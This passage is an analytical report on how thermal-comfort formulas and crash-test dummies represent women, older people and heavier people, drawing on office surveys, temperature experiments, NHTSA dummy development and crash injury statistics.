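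| Average summer temperature in the 100 buildings, and PMV's neutral temperature for desk work in 0.6 clo | 1.2 °C |
| PMV's neutral temperatures at 1.0 and 1.2 met | 1.4 °C |
| PMV's neutral temperatures in a short-sleeved shirt and trousers, and in a winter suit | 3.1 °C |

Clothing could therefore explain more than anything else, but only if men wear winter suits in July. Parkinson and colleagues say there is little evidence that men's and women's summer office clothes differ much. Of the reasons men and women gave for being dissatisfied, an inflexible dress code was the least common for both, and a lack of control over the temperature was the most common.

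The survey was voluntary, and 45% of the responses came from California. The analysis did not include room temperatures, so the link to overcooling is an inference. Parkinson and colleagues looked for support in 16,791 tweets about cold offices. Women wrote 66% of the tweets whose author's sex could be guessed from a name, though they made up an estimated 55% of American Twitter users. Their complaints rose in summer, while men's rose only in winter. But the researchers searched only for complaints about cold, so the tweets don't measure how many people were too hot.

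The simplest fix would be to raise summer thermostats to the recommended range. This would save energy and require no change to the formula or the assumed metabolic rate.

### Cold-prone people of both sexes

Sex may be a poor guide to who feels cold. In experiments for *Implications of lower indoor temperatures*, Rupp, Piil and colleagues (2023) found cold-sensitive and cold-resilient people among both men and women. The cold-sensitive group's resting metabolic rate was 18% lower than the cold-resilient group's, after allowing for clothing and other influences on heat loss. Men's and women's neutral temperatures differed by 0.9 °C, a larger gap than in Fanger's day, but their skin temperatures and perception of the temperature did not differ. Rupp and colleagues concluded that typical workplace settings do not seem to discriminate between the sexes because of physiology, but may disadvantage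 cold-sensitive people.

A field study in a Tokyo office found a similar pattern. Biswas, Ishii and colleagues (2025), in *Association of thermal perceptions, metabolic rate, clothing, and local skin temperature*, gave 89 workers a questionnaire about "cold constitution", a Japanese term for feeling the cold more than others do. In summer, 11 of the 17 women and 18 of the 72 men were classed as cold-prone. Women were far more likely than men to be cold-prone, but most of the cold-prone workers were men, so a remedy aimed only at women would have missed most of the people affected.

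In summer, with the air at about 25 °C, the cold-prone workers reported feeling cooler than their colleagues and wanted a warmer room. This was still true after adjusting for sex and body mass index. In winter the room was just as warm, everyone wore more clothing, and the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly. The cold-prone workers also had lower metabolic rates, but Biswas and colleagues calculated those from height, weight, age and sex instead of measuring them. Rupp and colleagues' measurements are therefore better evidence that low heat production is part of the cause.

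People still disagree about the temperature in warmer offices. *The conditions of office environment and perceived evaluation of workers* (2026) covers 56 workers in 15 Tokyo offices that averaged 25.3 °C in summer, more than two degrees warmer than the 100 buildings in REHVA's example. Men tended to be less comfortable as the temperature rose, and women as it fell. In an experiment reported in *Leveraging Personal Data to Enhance Machine Learning for Personalized Comfort Measurement*, the median vote was on the cool side of neutral for women and on the warm side for men. Operators can remove needless discomfort by no longer overcooling offices, but any temperature they choose for a shared space will still suit some people better than others.

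### Temperature and test scores

Many people think discomfort makes their work worse. In the American survey, 42% of women said the temperature interfered with their work, while 31% of women and 44% of men said it helped.

*Battle for the thermostat* (Chang and Kajackaite, 2019) reports the most often cited experiment on this question. The researchers paid 543 students in Berlin for correct answers in rooms between 16 and 33 °C. The students had five minutes to add up as many sets of five two-digit numbers as they could, and another five to build German words from ten letters. They also answered three trick questions that test whether people check their first intuition.

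| Change for each extra degree | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Correct sums | +1.76% | -0.63% (not significant) |
| Word task | +1.03% | -0.6% (not significant) |
| Trick questions | no significant effect | no significant effect |

Chang and Kajackaite concluded that mixed workplaces should be significantly warmer than current standards recommend. Their evidence is weaker than this conclusion suggests. In a group that is half women, the estimates for sums imply a net gain of about 0.4% per degree, and across the whole sample the effect of temperature was indistinguishable from zero. The slopes also depend on some rooms that were colder or hotter than almost any office. Only 71 students worked at 25 to 30 °C, the range to which an employer might plausibly raise the thermostat. All the students knew that the experiment was about temperature, which could have affected how hard they tried.

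Later experiments did not find the same pattern. *Temperature does not affect cognitive performance of men and women differently* tested 24 women and 24 men, each at 20, 25 and 30 °C, and found no significant effect of temperature or sex. Comparing each person with themselves makes the design more sensitive for its size, but 48 people may still be too few to detect a change of 1 or 2%. Stroom, Kok and colleagues (2021), in *Turning up the heat*, compared 257 people at 22 and 28 °C, all in the same clothes and after an hour to adjust. Their decisions were equally good at both temperatures. Only the men expected to do significantly worse in the heat, and they didn't, which is a reason to be careful with the survey answers above.

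Analyses that pool earlier studies have produced different results on whether temperature affects office work. Porras-Salazar, Schiavon and colleagues (2021), in *Meta-analysis of 35 studies examining the effect of indoor temperature*, found no relationship between temperature and office work performance from 18 to 34 °C, though they noted that this does not prove there is no effect. They advised against using any of the existing models in practice. Keene, McCord and colleagues (2025) analysed field and laboratory studies and found that performance could improve when temperatures moved towards a range they had defined in advance. Lan, Tang and colleagues, in *Cognitive performance was reduced by higher air temperature*, kept 18 men and 18 women comfortable at 24, 26 and 28 °C by changing their clothing and the air speed, and still found worse performance in warmer air.

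It is well established that women are less comfortable than men in a standard office, but it is less clear that this discomfort reduces output. Discomfort is reason enough to change the thermostat, but raising the temperature may not increase productivity.

### Age, disability and climate

ASHRAE finds no difference in the temperatures that older and younger people prefer, and Parkinson and colleagues found no meaningful difference in satisfaction between age groups in offices. Older people do produce less heat. Standard equations, applied to the average height and weight of Dutch adults, give people aged 65 to 75 a metabolic rate about 9% lower than that of people aged 30 to 40.

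Age can make a large difference to comfort outdoors. *Designing for mild winters*, a study of parks in a subtropical city, used an index combining temperature, wind, humidity and sunshine. The neutral value, at which people feel neither warm nor cool, was 18.6 °C for people under 60 and 23.1 °C for those over 75. Women's and men's values differed by only about 0.3 °C. People in a park are exposed to wind and sun, and few office workers are over 75, so the result is more relevant to public spaces and care homes than to offices.

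There is much less evidence about disabled people. The American survey analysis compares sexes, ages and regions but not disabled and non-disabled workers. Some medical conditions clearly affect comfort. In Raynaud's disease, for example, small blood vessels in the fingers and toes close up in the cold, and National Geographic notes that this happens at temperatures that are far from extreme. An employer can't learn from an average vote what temperature such a person needs.

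Evidence is mixed on whether people from hot climates prefer warmer rooms. Fanger found that people who had just arrived from the tropics preferred the usual temperature, but a 2015 article in The Conversation reports that some office workers in the tropics want warmer rooms than Fanger's model predicts. It also argues that a thermostat set for Europeans will be too low for Asians, who weigh on average 30% less. The article infers this from body size without measuring it, and the chamber results for women show how much such inferences can overestimate the difference in preferred temperature.

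### Recalibrating the formula in a museum

One possible fix is to keep the shared thermostat but replace the standard metabolic rate with one that suits the people who use the building. Kramer, Schellen, Kingma and colleagues (2017) tried this at the Hermitage Amsterdam museum in *Improving rational thermal comfort prediction by using subpopulation characteristics*. Over most of a year, they varied the temperature between 19.5 and 24 °C and asked 1,121 visitors how warm they felt. They then used a computer to search for the metabolic rate at which PMV would match each visitor's vote.

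| Group | Median calibrated rate |
|---|---|
| Men aged 30 to 40 | 1.67 met |
| Women aged 30 to 40 | 1.60 met |
| Men aged 65 to 75 | 1.50 met |
| Women aged 65 to 75 | 1.44 met |

The older visitors' rates were about 10% lower than the younger visitors', close to what the standard equations predict. The women's rates were only about 4% lower than the men's, which is close to the 5% difference compatible with the Danish chamber measurements and far below 20 or 35%.

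These are indirect estimates of heat production. The method attributes every difference between a vote and the formula to metabolism, including differences due to taste, expectations or a wrong estimate of someone's clothing. Some individual results were below 70 or above 150 watts per square metre, which Kramer and colleagues consider unrealistic. They trust the medians because they assume the other influences are spread evenly across the groups.

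Recalibration did not improve the predictions in this museum. Most visitors were older women whose metabolic rates happened to be close to the standard value of 1.50 met, so the median for all visitors was 1.51. When the recent outdoor temperature was added, the formula explained 80% of the day-to-day variation in the average vote, up from 75%.

The method should be more useful where the visitors differ from the standard assumption. In clothing of 0.6 clo, PMV's neutral temperature is about 1.1 °C higher for the older women than for the younger men, so a museum with mostly young visitors should be cooler than one with mostly old visitors. The method helps less with a mixed group. If half of an office's staff are at 1.0 met and half at 1.2, entering 1.2 for everyone leaves the first half 1.4 °C too cold and the second half comfortable. Entering the average, 1.1, leaves the first half about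 0.7 °C too cold and the second half about 0.7 °C too warm.

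## How crash-test dummies stand in for people

People can vote on the temperature of an office, but severe crashes are too dangerous to test on volunteers, so engineers use dummies instead. There are several steps between studying real bodies and designing a seat belt.

Surveys of people's height, weight and other dimensions determine a dummy's size and mass. Researchers then study how a body of that size moves. Volunteers ride sleds that stop abruptly but harmlessly, and researchers use donated bodies for the violent tests. They draw a band, called a corridor, around the average response, and engineers adjust the dummy's joints, springs and padding until it responds within that band. A dummy therefore represents an average in both size and movement, and the average movement can be based on very few people. For example, the upper-chest corridor for the newest American female dummy comes from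 the bodies of six small women (Hutter, Moorhouse and colleagues, 2026, *NHTSA's THOR-05F Development Update*).

A dummy's ribs are designed to bend without breaking, so researchers have to estimate injuries from its readings. They give a dummy and a donated body the same impact, compare the dummy's reading with the body's injuries, and repeat this until they can fit a curve relating the reading to the risk of injury. An injury criterion is a limit on the reading, chosen to match a given risk. Regulators use these limits to decide whether a car passes, and rating programmes convert the risks into stars. Carmakers then adjust the belts and airbags until the readings are low enough.

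### From chest deflection to a star rating

Most frontal tests use a family of dummies called the Hybrid III. According to NHTSA (2025), the small female version has six spring-steel ribs fixed to a steel spine. A sensor measures chest deflection, which is how far the crash pushes the breastbone towards the spine.

The American star ratings use this formula to turn the deflection, d, in millimetres, into the chance of a serious chest injury, such as several broken ribs:

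risk = 1 / (1 + e^(10.5456 - k · d^0.4612))

The constant k is 1.568 for the mid-sized male dummy and 1.7212 for the small female.

| Chest deflection | Risk, male dummy | Risk, small female dummy |
|---|---|---|
| 34 mm | 7% | 14% (European limit) |
| 42 mm | 15% (European limit) | 29% |
| 52 mm | 30% | 53% (US limit) |
| 63 mm | 51% (US limit) | 75% |

The same chest deflection is up to twice as dangerous for the small female, because her chest is shallower and the deflection is a larger fraction of its depth. On this curve, occupants of a car that only just meets the US federal standard have about an even chance of a serious chest injury in the test crash. The European limits in the table allow a risk of about one in seven, in a similar but slightly slower crash (50 km/h instead of 56).

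The star ratings are stricter than the US standard. They combine the risks of injury to the head, neck, chest and thighs, and a seat earns five stars only if the combined risk is below about 10%. Even if all the other risks were zero, chest deflection would have to stay below about 38 mm in the male dummy and 31 mm in the small female dummy. A carmaker that wants five stars therefore designs for the rating, and the legal limit has little effect.

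### The Hybrid III and its scaled relatives

General Motors developed the Hybrid III male dummy in the 1970s, and NHTSA accepted it for compliance tests in 1986. It represents a man who is 175 cm tall and weighs 78 kg. It still occupies most of the front seats in official frontal tests.

| Frontal test | Driver | Front passenger |
|---|---|---|
| US federal standard | Male in some tests, small female in others | Male in some tests, small female in others |
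| US star rating | Male | Small female |
| European rules, crash across part of the car's front | Male | Male |
| European rules, crash across the full width | Male | Small female |

Engineers first focused on a dummy of the mid-sized man, then scaled that design down to a small woman and up to a large man, according to NHTSA's *Progress with THOR-05F, WorldSID-05F, and Female Crash Safety Research* (2026). The small woman is about 150 cm tall and weighs 49 kg, and the large man is 188 cm and 101 kg.

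Scaling assumes that two bodies are made of the same material and have the same shape, so every length in the second is λ times the matching length in the first. The second body's mass is then λ³ times the first's. Its bones can bear λ² times the force, because strength depends on cross-sectional area, and its chest can compress λ times as far before the ribs break. The small female dummy's chest is about 0.82 times as deep as the male's. The female limits of 52 and 34 mm come from multiplying the male limits of 63 and 42 mm by 0.82, not from tests of how far women's chests can compress.

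Scaling gets the small woman's total mass about right, because the ratio of the heights is 0.86 and its cube, 0.63, is also the ratio of the masses. But women's bodies also differ from men's in shape. TU Graz's *New study* (2026), a summary of Austrian crash research, lists pelvis width, chest circumference and shoulder geometry among the features of average women that no frontal or side dummy represents realistically. Pelvis shape matters because a lap belt should pull on bone. If the belt slides over the top of the pelvis, the body slips underneath it and the belt presses on the soft abdomen instead, which can cause serious internal injuries.

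Women also tend to have slimmer, weaker necks than men of the same height, so a scaled-down male neck is a poor model of a woman's. The fixed seating positions used in tests are another problem. The US standard puts the seat all the way forward for the small female dummy and halfway along its track for the male dummy, while real drivers sit wherever they can reach the pedals and see out. NHTSA is now measuring how men and women of many sizes sit and where drivers put their feet.

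The small female dummy wears a chest jacket, a padded vest that represents flesh and breasts. NHTSA admits that no manufacturer had made a jacket that met its specifications since the dummy entered the regulations in 2000. The two sheets of the official drawing put the breasts in different places. Two companies made jackets of different shapes, and later studies found that dummies wearing them performed differently in the official tests. From about 2006, NHTSA dealt with the difference by testing each car with whichever brand of jacket its maker had used. The Chrysler court had ruled against the first dummy over much the same problem. NHTSA published corrected specifications in January 2025.

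### People without a dummy

A mid-sized male dummy and a small female dummy can't represent everyone, because many people fall outside their size range or differ from them in more than size. In the US government's health survey for 2015 to 2018, for example, the average woman weighed about as much as the male dummy but was 14 cm shorter. Neither dummy has that build, and scaling one of them would not produce it.

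Heavy people of both sexes are outside the range. The average American man in the same survey weighed about 91 kg, 13 kg more than the dummy that represents him. The large male dummy would be a closer match for many men, but it was not among the four adult dummies used in the government's frontal and side tests in January 2023. Weight also changes how a belt works, because soft tissue can hold the lap belt away from the pelvis. In November 2025 NHTSA proposed to measure as many as 2,000 people over three years to update its dummies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Agency Seeks New Crash Test Dummies as Americans Fatten* (2025). The agency said the main change in the population was the large increase in Americans' body mass.

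The chest formula also assumes an age of 35, though this is less visible. Its constant, 10.5456, is 12.597 - 0.05861 · age, with the age set to 35. At age 65, a deflection of 42 mm in the male dummy means a 50% risk of serious injury, compared with 15% at age 35. Regulators could therefore account better for older people without building a new dummy, by choosing a higher age and lowering the deflection limit. But a belt that presses less hard on the chest lets the head and body travel further forward, so the pressure can only be reduced so far.

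### THOR-05F

NHTSA intends to replace the small female Hybrid III with a dummy called THOR-05F. The agency and the dummy maker Humanetics built three prototypes between 2015 and 2018. In November 2025 the government released the design so that any manufacturer can build the dummy and carmakers can start testing with it. According to the U.S. Department of Transportation (2025), THOR-05F has more than 150 sensors, takes three times as many injury measurements as current dummies, and has a shape and crash response based on female bodies.

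Hutter and colleagues compared the new dummy with the one it would replace. They scored each dummy by roughly how many standard deviations its response was from the average human response, so a lower score is better. NHTSA aims for a score below 2.

| Body region | Small female Hybrid III | THOR-05F |
|---|---|---|
| Head | 1.77 | 1.05 |
| Neck | 2.08 | 1.11 |
| Shoulder | 2.14 | 0.71 |
| Chest | 4.25 | 1.50 |
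| Abdomen | 3.36 | 1.69 |
| Legs | 2.35 | 1.22 |
| Average | 2.66 | 1.21 |

The scaled dummy missed the target everywhere except the head and did worst in the chest, whose limits the previous calculation derived from the male's. This is the most direct measurement of what scaling gets wrong, although some of THOR-05F's improvement must come from four decades of better engineering rather than from using women's data. The human data are also limited. THOR-05F's best chest score (0.48) came from matching lower-chest corridors that researchers had scaled from those for a mid-sized man, which were based on seven bodies. That score therefore measures how closely the dummy resembles a scaled man at that point, rather than a woman.

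A lifelike chest is hard to make durable, because ribs that bend like a small woman's also break easily. The 2018 version survived six full-vehicle crashes in the front seats. It then failed a harsher sled test that simulated the back seat at 56 km/h, with a belt that neither tightened at the start of the crash nor gave way under load. The test permanently deformed the ribs, broke sensors and caused data loss. NHTSA changed the chest's materials, shape and sensor placement, then repeated the test without significant damage. Engineers measured 69 distances between points on the ribs before and after, and none had changed by 3 mm or more. The changes made the chest only slightly less realistic, raising its score from 1.4 to 1.5.

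The agency also ran 570 tests at four laboratories to see whether different copies of the dummy give the same readings. For every measurement, the standard deviation was below 10% of the average. The Chrysler decision calls for this kind of evidence.

The remaining work is mostly on injury criteria. NHTSA is still developing them for the neck, chest, abdomen, pelvis, thigh and hip, shin and ankle, partly by subjecting female cadavers and the dummy to the same impacts. Until it finishes, nobody can reliably convert the forces and deflections measured by the dummy's 150 sensors into injury risks or pass marks. NHTSA also plans to crash the same car models with the old and new dummies, to check that the proposed limits are reasonable.

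Price is another obstacle. Each THOR-05F costs over $1 million, according to AllMind's *The female crash test dummy has been a long time coming*.

Critics also object to THOR-05F's size. Like its predecessor, it is a 5th-percentile female dummy, and TU Graz points out that 95% of women are taller and heavier. Corina Klug, who coordinated the Austrian research, says that models of very small women often can't represent what her team sees in real accidents. NHTSA has good reasons to want a small dummy, since short drivers sit closest to the airbag. But even an accurate model of a small woman doesn't represent an average one, and the agency is still collecting data to help it decide whether it needs an average-female dummy.

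The equivalent dummy for side crashes, WorldSID-05F, is further behind. In early tests, its chest was not lifelike enough and its pelvic bones did not stay in place inside the artificial flesh. The first redesigned parts were not durable. A second redesign, with a different rib material, performed well in computer simulations. In 2026, NHTSA reported that the manufacturer was making the parts. The agency will develop injury criteria only after the redesign proves acceptable.

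### American rules in December 2026

US regulations do not yet include THOR-05F or its male counterpart, THOR-50M. NHTSA proposed adding THOR-50M in September 2023, and Humanetics' *US Spring 2024 Regulatory Agenda Confirms THOR-50M Final Rule* gives November 2024 as the planned date for the final rule. In late 2026, companies were still commenting on the specifications. In a letter of 20 November 2026, listed by Targeted News Service, the carmakers' trade association asked NHTSA to drop a test of the dummy's face. In early December, Humanetics asked for more time to comment on another face test, according to Targeted News Service.

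THOR-05F needs its own final rule before NHTSA can consider it for star ratings or safety standards. When the design came out, the plan was to add it to the ratings in 2027 or 2028, according to Particle.news' *DOT Releases THOR-05F Design, Launching First Advanced Female Crash Dummy*. In its 2026 report to Congress, NHTSA still said it sought to meet or beat its deadlines for the advanced female dummies. But in August 2026 it proposed delaying its updated crashworthiness ratings by two years, according to PolicyRisk's summary of the notice, *NHTSA Axes Old Tests* (2026). If the dummy arrives with those ratings, drivers will see the first results in 2029 or 2030. The campaign group Women Drive Too wrote to NHTSA on 16 October, the last day for comments, asking for faster progress.

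Congress could force the agency to act by passing the She DRIVES Act, a bipartisan Senate bill. According to PolicyRisk's *She DRIVES Act*, the bill would require THOR dummies of a mid-sized man and a small woman in frontal tests, and WorldSID dummies of the same two sizes in side tests. It would also make the government set injury criteria for seven regions of the body, from the head to the lower legs. The first rule change would be due 15 days after the bill became law, according to Legisletter's *S. 161*. That would be very fast for the agency, which took more than ten years to correct a dummy's jacket after carmakers petitioned it.

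A committee sent the bill to the full Senate on 31 July 2025, and Legisletter showed no further action as of June 2026. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027. The dummies it names would improve the tests for small women, but none of them represents the average woman.

### Average women and virtual bodies

The only dummies of an average woman are for rear-end crashes. European research projects developed them to study whiplash, a soft-tissue injury of the neck. One of them, EvaRID, exists as a computer model and an early prototype. *Average female and male dummy responses in rear impact tests* (Svensson, 2026) reports noticeable differences in how average-female and average-male dummies moved in experiments at 16 km/h. TU Graz notes that no official test uses an average-female dummy yet.

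Computer simulations are a cheaper way to test more kinds of bodies. A human body model divides bones, organs and soft tissue into a great many small pieces, each with its own shape and stiffness. The computer calculates how the pieces push and pull on each other at each tiny time step of a simulated car crash. Engineers can then see the strain on each rib, which they can't measure with a dummy that has six steel bands for ribs. They can also change the body's sex, weight, age or posture without building a new dummy.

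NHTSA already uses these models in research. One study varied models of mid-sized women to see how much their injury risk differs in frontal crashes, and another used average male and female models to look for belts and airbags that minimise brain and chest injuries. A third project used medical scans to build variation in rib cage and pelvis shape into the models. This research follows Daniels's advice to design for a range more closely than any single dummy can, because it tests for differences between women of similar size.

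Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for consumers, has tested cars with both dummies and human body models in different seat positions since January 2026, according to TU Graz. The seat positions matter because belts and airbags are not designed for a passenger who has pushed the seat far back or reclined it. A poor rating puts commercial pressure on carmakers but doesn't legally keep a car off the road. TU Graz also wants approval tests to cover different body shapes and ratings to reward belts that adjust their force to the occupant.

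A simulation can give identical results every time, which would satisfy the Chrysler court's demand for repeatability, but those results can still be wrong. Carmakers need physical crashes to check the simulated car, and researchers need measurements from real people to check the simulated body. Those measurements are still incomplete for average-sized women. NHTSA says it needs more frontal sled tests to validate its models of them, and it is collecting data on women over 70 and women with obesity for the same purpose.

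## How much of women's higher injury risk comes from the dummies

No official crash test uses a dummy of an average woman, and women are more likely than men to be injured in a similar crash. In their injury study, *Sex-Based Differences in Odds of Motor Vehicle Crash Injury Outcomes* (2026), Craig, Atwood and colleagues write that they "did not attempt to identify causes". NHTSA nevertheless presented the study in a 2026 press release as confirming the need for a female dummy, which encouraged readers to attribute women's higher risk to the lack of one.

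### The size of the gap

Craig and colleagues combined two national samples of American crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing, one covering 2000 to 2015 and the other 2017 to 2022. The records describe about 177,000 people, who represent 98 million nationwide. They excluded children under 13 from the analysis.

Researchers grade injuries from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal), with 2 as moderate and 3 as serious. The news agency AP gives a broken bone or concussion as examples of a moderate injury and a collapsed lung as an example of a serious one. Craig and colleagues defined 25 outcomes, such as a moderate or worse head injury, and examined each in six groups of crashes: frontal, near-side, far-side, rear, those four combined, and rollovers. They used the resulting 150 statistical models to estimate the effect of sex while holding constant up to 22 other factors, including age, height,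 seat, belt use, type of vehicle and change in speed.

Women's odds of injury were significantly higher than men's in 39 of the 150 models (26%). The difference was not significant in the rest, with women's odds higher in 81 and lower in 30. If sex made no difference, chance would produce about four significant results in each direction, so finding 39 in one direction and none in the other is strong evidence of a real gap. However, the 39 results overlap, because a woman who breaks an ankle in a frontal crash counts towards the results for ankles, for legs and for injuries overall, and again in the combined group of crashes.

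In frontal crashes, women's odds of a moderate or worse injury were 46% higher than men's (95% confidence interval 18 to 81%). Their odds of a foot or ankle injury of that severity were 128% higher (23 to 321%).

NHTSA calls these increases in risk in its press release, but they are increases in odds, the measure used earlier for complaints about office temperatures. According to the study's weighted counts, about 6.2% of men in frontal crashes had a moderate or worse injury, so their odds were 0.066 (6.2 divided by 93.8). Raising those odds by 46% gives 0.096, or a risk of 8.8%, which is 42% higher than 6.2%. The error matters little here because most people in these crashes don't have an injury that serious.

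The same counts show that 7.4% of women had a moderate or worse injury in frontal crashes, so the gap before adjustment was about 20%. Adjusting widened the gap, probably partly because 17% of the men in the full sample were not wearing a seat belt, compared with 14% of the women, which raised the men's unadjusted rate.

The size of the adjusted gap also depends on how Craig and colleagues handled missing data. About 68% of the records lacked at least one fact they needed, and 47% lacked the change in speed, the main measure of how violent a crash was. They filled in each missing value from a comparable record and repeated the process ten times. If they had used only complete records, the gap in moderate or worse injuries across all crashes except rollovers would have been 85% instead of 39%. An earlier version of the study, from 2023, wrongly left out people with no injury to the body part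 in question, and its results for body parts were split about evenly between higher odds for women and higher odds for men. Correcting the error shifted the results towards higher odds for women.

Age and body mass have larger effects than sex on the worst outcomes. The table gives odds ratios for frontal crashes, so 1.46 means the odds are 46% higher.

| Comparison | Moderate or worse injury | Serious or worse | Severe or worse | Death |
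|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 1.46 | 1.16 (not significant) | 1.03 (not significant) | 0.82 (not significant) |
| Aged 65 and over, compared with 13 to 24 | 3.07 | 4.56 | 4.82 | 8.58 |
| Body mass index of 30 or more, compared with 18.5 to 25 | 1.30 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 1.86 |

Women's disadvantage fades as the injuries get worse, while that of older people grows.

According to NHTSA, height had no significant association with injury in 86% of the outcomes studied, so women's extra risk is not simply a result of being shorter. This is a problem for the scaled-down small female dummy, which represents height better than any other difference between the sexes.

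TU Graz made a more closely matched comparison using Austrian crashes from 2012 to 2024. When a man and a woman were in the same car, the woman's risk of injury was 1.6 times the man's. At lower collision speeds, women's risk of serious injury or death was more than twice as high. The gap was clearest among people over 50, and women had a disproportionate number of injuries to the chest, spine, arms and legs.

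Two people in the same car are in the same crash but in different seats. TU Graz found that sitting on the passenger side strongly affects the risk for both sexes, and women sit there more often. Some of the factor of 1.6 may therefore be due to where women sit.

### Different cars and different crashes

The best-known challenge to the view that dummies explain women's higher injury risk comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group supported by American car insurers. Its paper *Injury risks and crashworthiness benefits for females and males* (Brumbelow and Jermakian, 2021) argues that earlier researchers had compared women and men in different cars and different kinds of crash. The University of Virginia's *Why Do Women and Obese Passengers Suffer the Worst Car-Crash Injuries?* reports the widely quoted figure that belted women were 47% more likely than belted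 men to suffer a severe injury. The university lists controls for age, height, weight and crash severity, but not for the vehicle.

Around 70% of the women in the IIHS data crashed in cars, compared with about 60% of the men, AP reported. More than 20% of the men crashed in pickups, compared with fewer than 5% of the women. Vehicle weight affects injury risk because the lighter vehicle in a head-on collision undergoes the larger change in speed. If a 1,500 kg car hits a 2,500 kg pickup head-on, the car's speed changes about 1.7 times as much as the pickup's. Men were also more likely to be driving the striking vehicle, whose driver is at lower risk than the driver of the struck one.

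Before adjustment, women drivers in frontal crashes had 3.1 times men's odds of a moderate or worse injury and 1.9 times their odds of a serious or worse one. When Brumbelow and Jermakian compared only similar crashes and added controls, the ratio for moderate or worse injuries fell to 2.23, removing about 40% of the excess. For serious injuries other than those to the arms and legs, the ratio was 0.98, or practically no difference. They did not find any significant differences in side crashes.

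They concluded that women may need specific protection against moderate arm and leg injuries, but that much of the remaining gap in injury risk between women and men comes from differences in their vehicles and crashes. If so, a better dummy would not reduce that part of the gap, but making heavy vehicles less dangerous to light ones might.

The argument holds for part of the gap, but 2.23 is still a large ratio. The result for serious injuries is less reassuring than it looks, because its confidence interval of 0.56 to 1.7 allows for women having up to 70% higher odds. Craig and colleagues still found a 46% gap in frontal crashes after controlling for vehicle type, the relative weight of the two vehicles and their structural compatibility. TU Graz removed differences between vehicles altogether by comparing occupants of the same car.

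A later IIHS study, *Comparison of male and female SUV-driver injury rates in similar crashes*, covered only belted SUV drivers in head-on crashes in 13 states between 2017 and 2023. Women were 17% more likely than men to suffer a serious or fatal injury. When the other vehicle was also an SUV, the difference was 11% and no longer statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the difference is clear only for minor injuries. But the confidence interval for the 11% runs from -4% to 28%, which includes the original 17%, so this result doesn't show that the gap closes when both vehicles are SUVs.

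### Deaths

Most people who die in crashes are men. Craig and colleagues' weighted counts for all crashes except rollovers include about 210,000 men and 114,000 women who died. Much of that difference reflects how often men drive and how they drive, including their speed, so the relevant question is whether men or women are more likely to die in the same crash.

An earlier NHTSA team, led by Eun Young Noh, estimated how much more likely women are to die than men in similar crashes by comparing drivers with front-seat passengers in the same vehicle. If 90 female drivers died for every 100 of their male passengers, and 85 male drivers died for every 100 of their male passengers, a female driver would be 6% more likely to die than a male driver, since 90 divided by 85 is about 1.06. Because each driver is compared with a passenger in the same crash, differences in vehicles and speeds largely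 cancel out.

| Model years | Women's extra risk of death |
|---|---|
| 1960 to 2009 | 18.3% |
| 2010 to 2020 | 6.3% |
| 2015 to 2020 | 2.9% (not significant) |

NHTSA credits newer equipment such as two-stage airbags and force-limiting seat belts. The small female dummy entered the regulations in 2000 and may have helped, since carmakers had to use it to show that their airbags were safe. But vehicle structures, belts and airbags all improved in the same period, so these figures don't show how much the dummy contributed.

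In *Female vs. male relative fatality risk in fatal motor vehicle crashes*, Abrams and Bass (2024) report a larger gap than NHTSA's 6.3%. Among 25-year-olds in passenger cars, women were 20% more likely to die than men in crashes from 1975 to 2020, and 12% more likely in crashes from 2010 to 2020. They say that known differences between the sexes do not explain this. The 12% figure includes crashes of much older cars, whereas NHTSA's covers only cars from model years 2010 to 2020, so the two results are compatible.

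It is less clear whether the injury gap is shrinking too. When Craig and colleagues compared vehicles from before and after model year 2009, the gap was smaller in the newer vehicles for 21 of 36 outcomes, but only one of those reductions was statistically significant. Newer vehicles were generally safer for both sexes. If modern belts and airbags mainly prevent fatal injuries to the head and chest, women could die at nearly the same rate as men and still break their ankles more often.

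### Two dummies in the same seat

Crash statistics can't show what would have happened if engineers had used a different dummy. Swedish researchers came closer to answering that by putting average-sized male and female dummies in seats already known to protect men and women unequally.

In *Rear Impact Responses of 50th Percentile Female and Male Dummies*, Carlsson, Kullgren and Svensson (2026) ran six sled tests using front seats from Saab 9-3s of model years 1998 to 2002. These seats have an active head restraint, which moves up and forwards to catch the head when a rear impact presses the occupant's back into the seat. Injury records show that the restraint reduced whiplash more for men than for women. The tests followed Euro NCAP's procedure for whiplash ratings, with a change in speed of 16 km/h and a peak acceleration of 10 g.

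With both dummies, the seat kept the neck injury criterion, the usual measure, well below its recommended limit of 15 m²/s². This criterion is calculated from the relative motion of the head and upper body, and is designed for retraction, in which the seat pushes the body forwards while the head lags behind.

The difference appeared in a version of the criterion for protraction, in which the head moves forwards relative to the body. The female dummy's value was almost twice as high. Carlsson and colleagues think the restraint may push an average woman's head forwards instead of just stopping it from falling back. That would explain why a seat that does well in a test with a male dummy protects women less well on the road.

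The female dummy also passed the usual test, so using it would not have been enough to expose the problem. The researchers therefore recommend both average-sized dummies and new injury criteria for forward neck movements.

The rear-impact experiments Svensson reported also included an Audi A4 seat, which had shown a significant difference between the sexes in real crashes too. Svensson's team notes that most, but not all, car models protect men better than women against whiplash.

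These experiments are the most direct evidence that testing with a male dummy can hide a danger to women. But there were only six tests, done more than 20 years ago on one seat with a prototype female dummy. They can show a plausible mechanism, but not how common it is in today's cars. They also provide little information about broken bones in frontal crashes. Whiplash usually counts as a minor injury on the scale that Craig and colleagues used, so most cases would not appear in their results.

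### Volvo's crash records

On 8 October 2026, several outlets reported that Volvo had closed the gap in injury risk between women and men. Jervis (2026) wrote in *Cars are more dangerous for women than men* that female passengers get less protection "unless they are in a Volvo", and Volvo Cars announced that research "proves" its cars protect the sexes equally. That research is *Designing for Equal Occupant Protection*, a 2026 conference paper by Jakobsson and Broberg, two of the company's safety specialists.

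Volvo has collected data on crashes of its cars in Sweden since 1970. An insurer notifies Volvo when a car's repairs cost more than a set amount, Volvo sends the owner a questionnaire, and a physician codes the injuries from medical records. Jakobsson and Broberg analysed 41,620 belted drivers. The table shows the share who had a moderate or worse injury.

| Model years | Men, all crashes | Women, all crashes | Men, frontal crashes | Women, frontal crashes |
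|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 9.3% | 12.3% | 10.8% | 11.4% |
| 1980s | 7.0% | 8.3% | 7.7% | 9.1% |
| 1990s | 4.1% | 4.4% | 4.7% | 4.3% |
| 2000s | 2.7% | 3.3% | 3.2% | 4.2% |
| 2010s | 2.0% | 2.1% | 2.2% | 2.8% |

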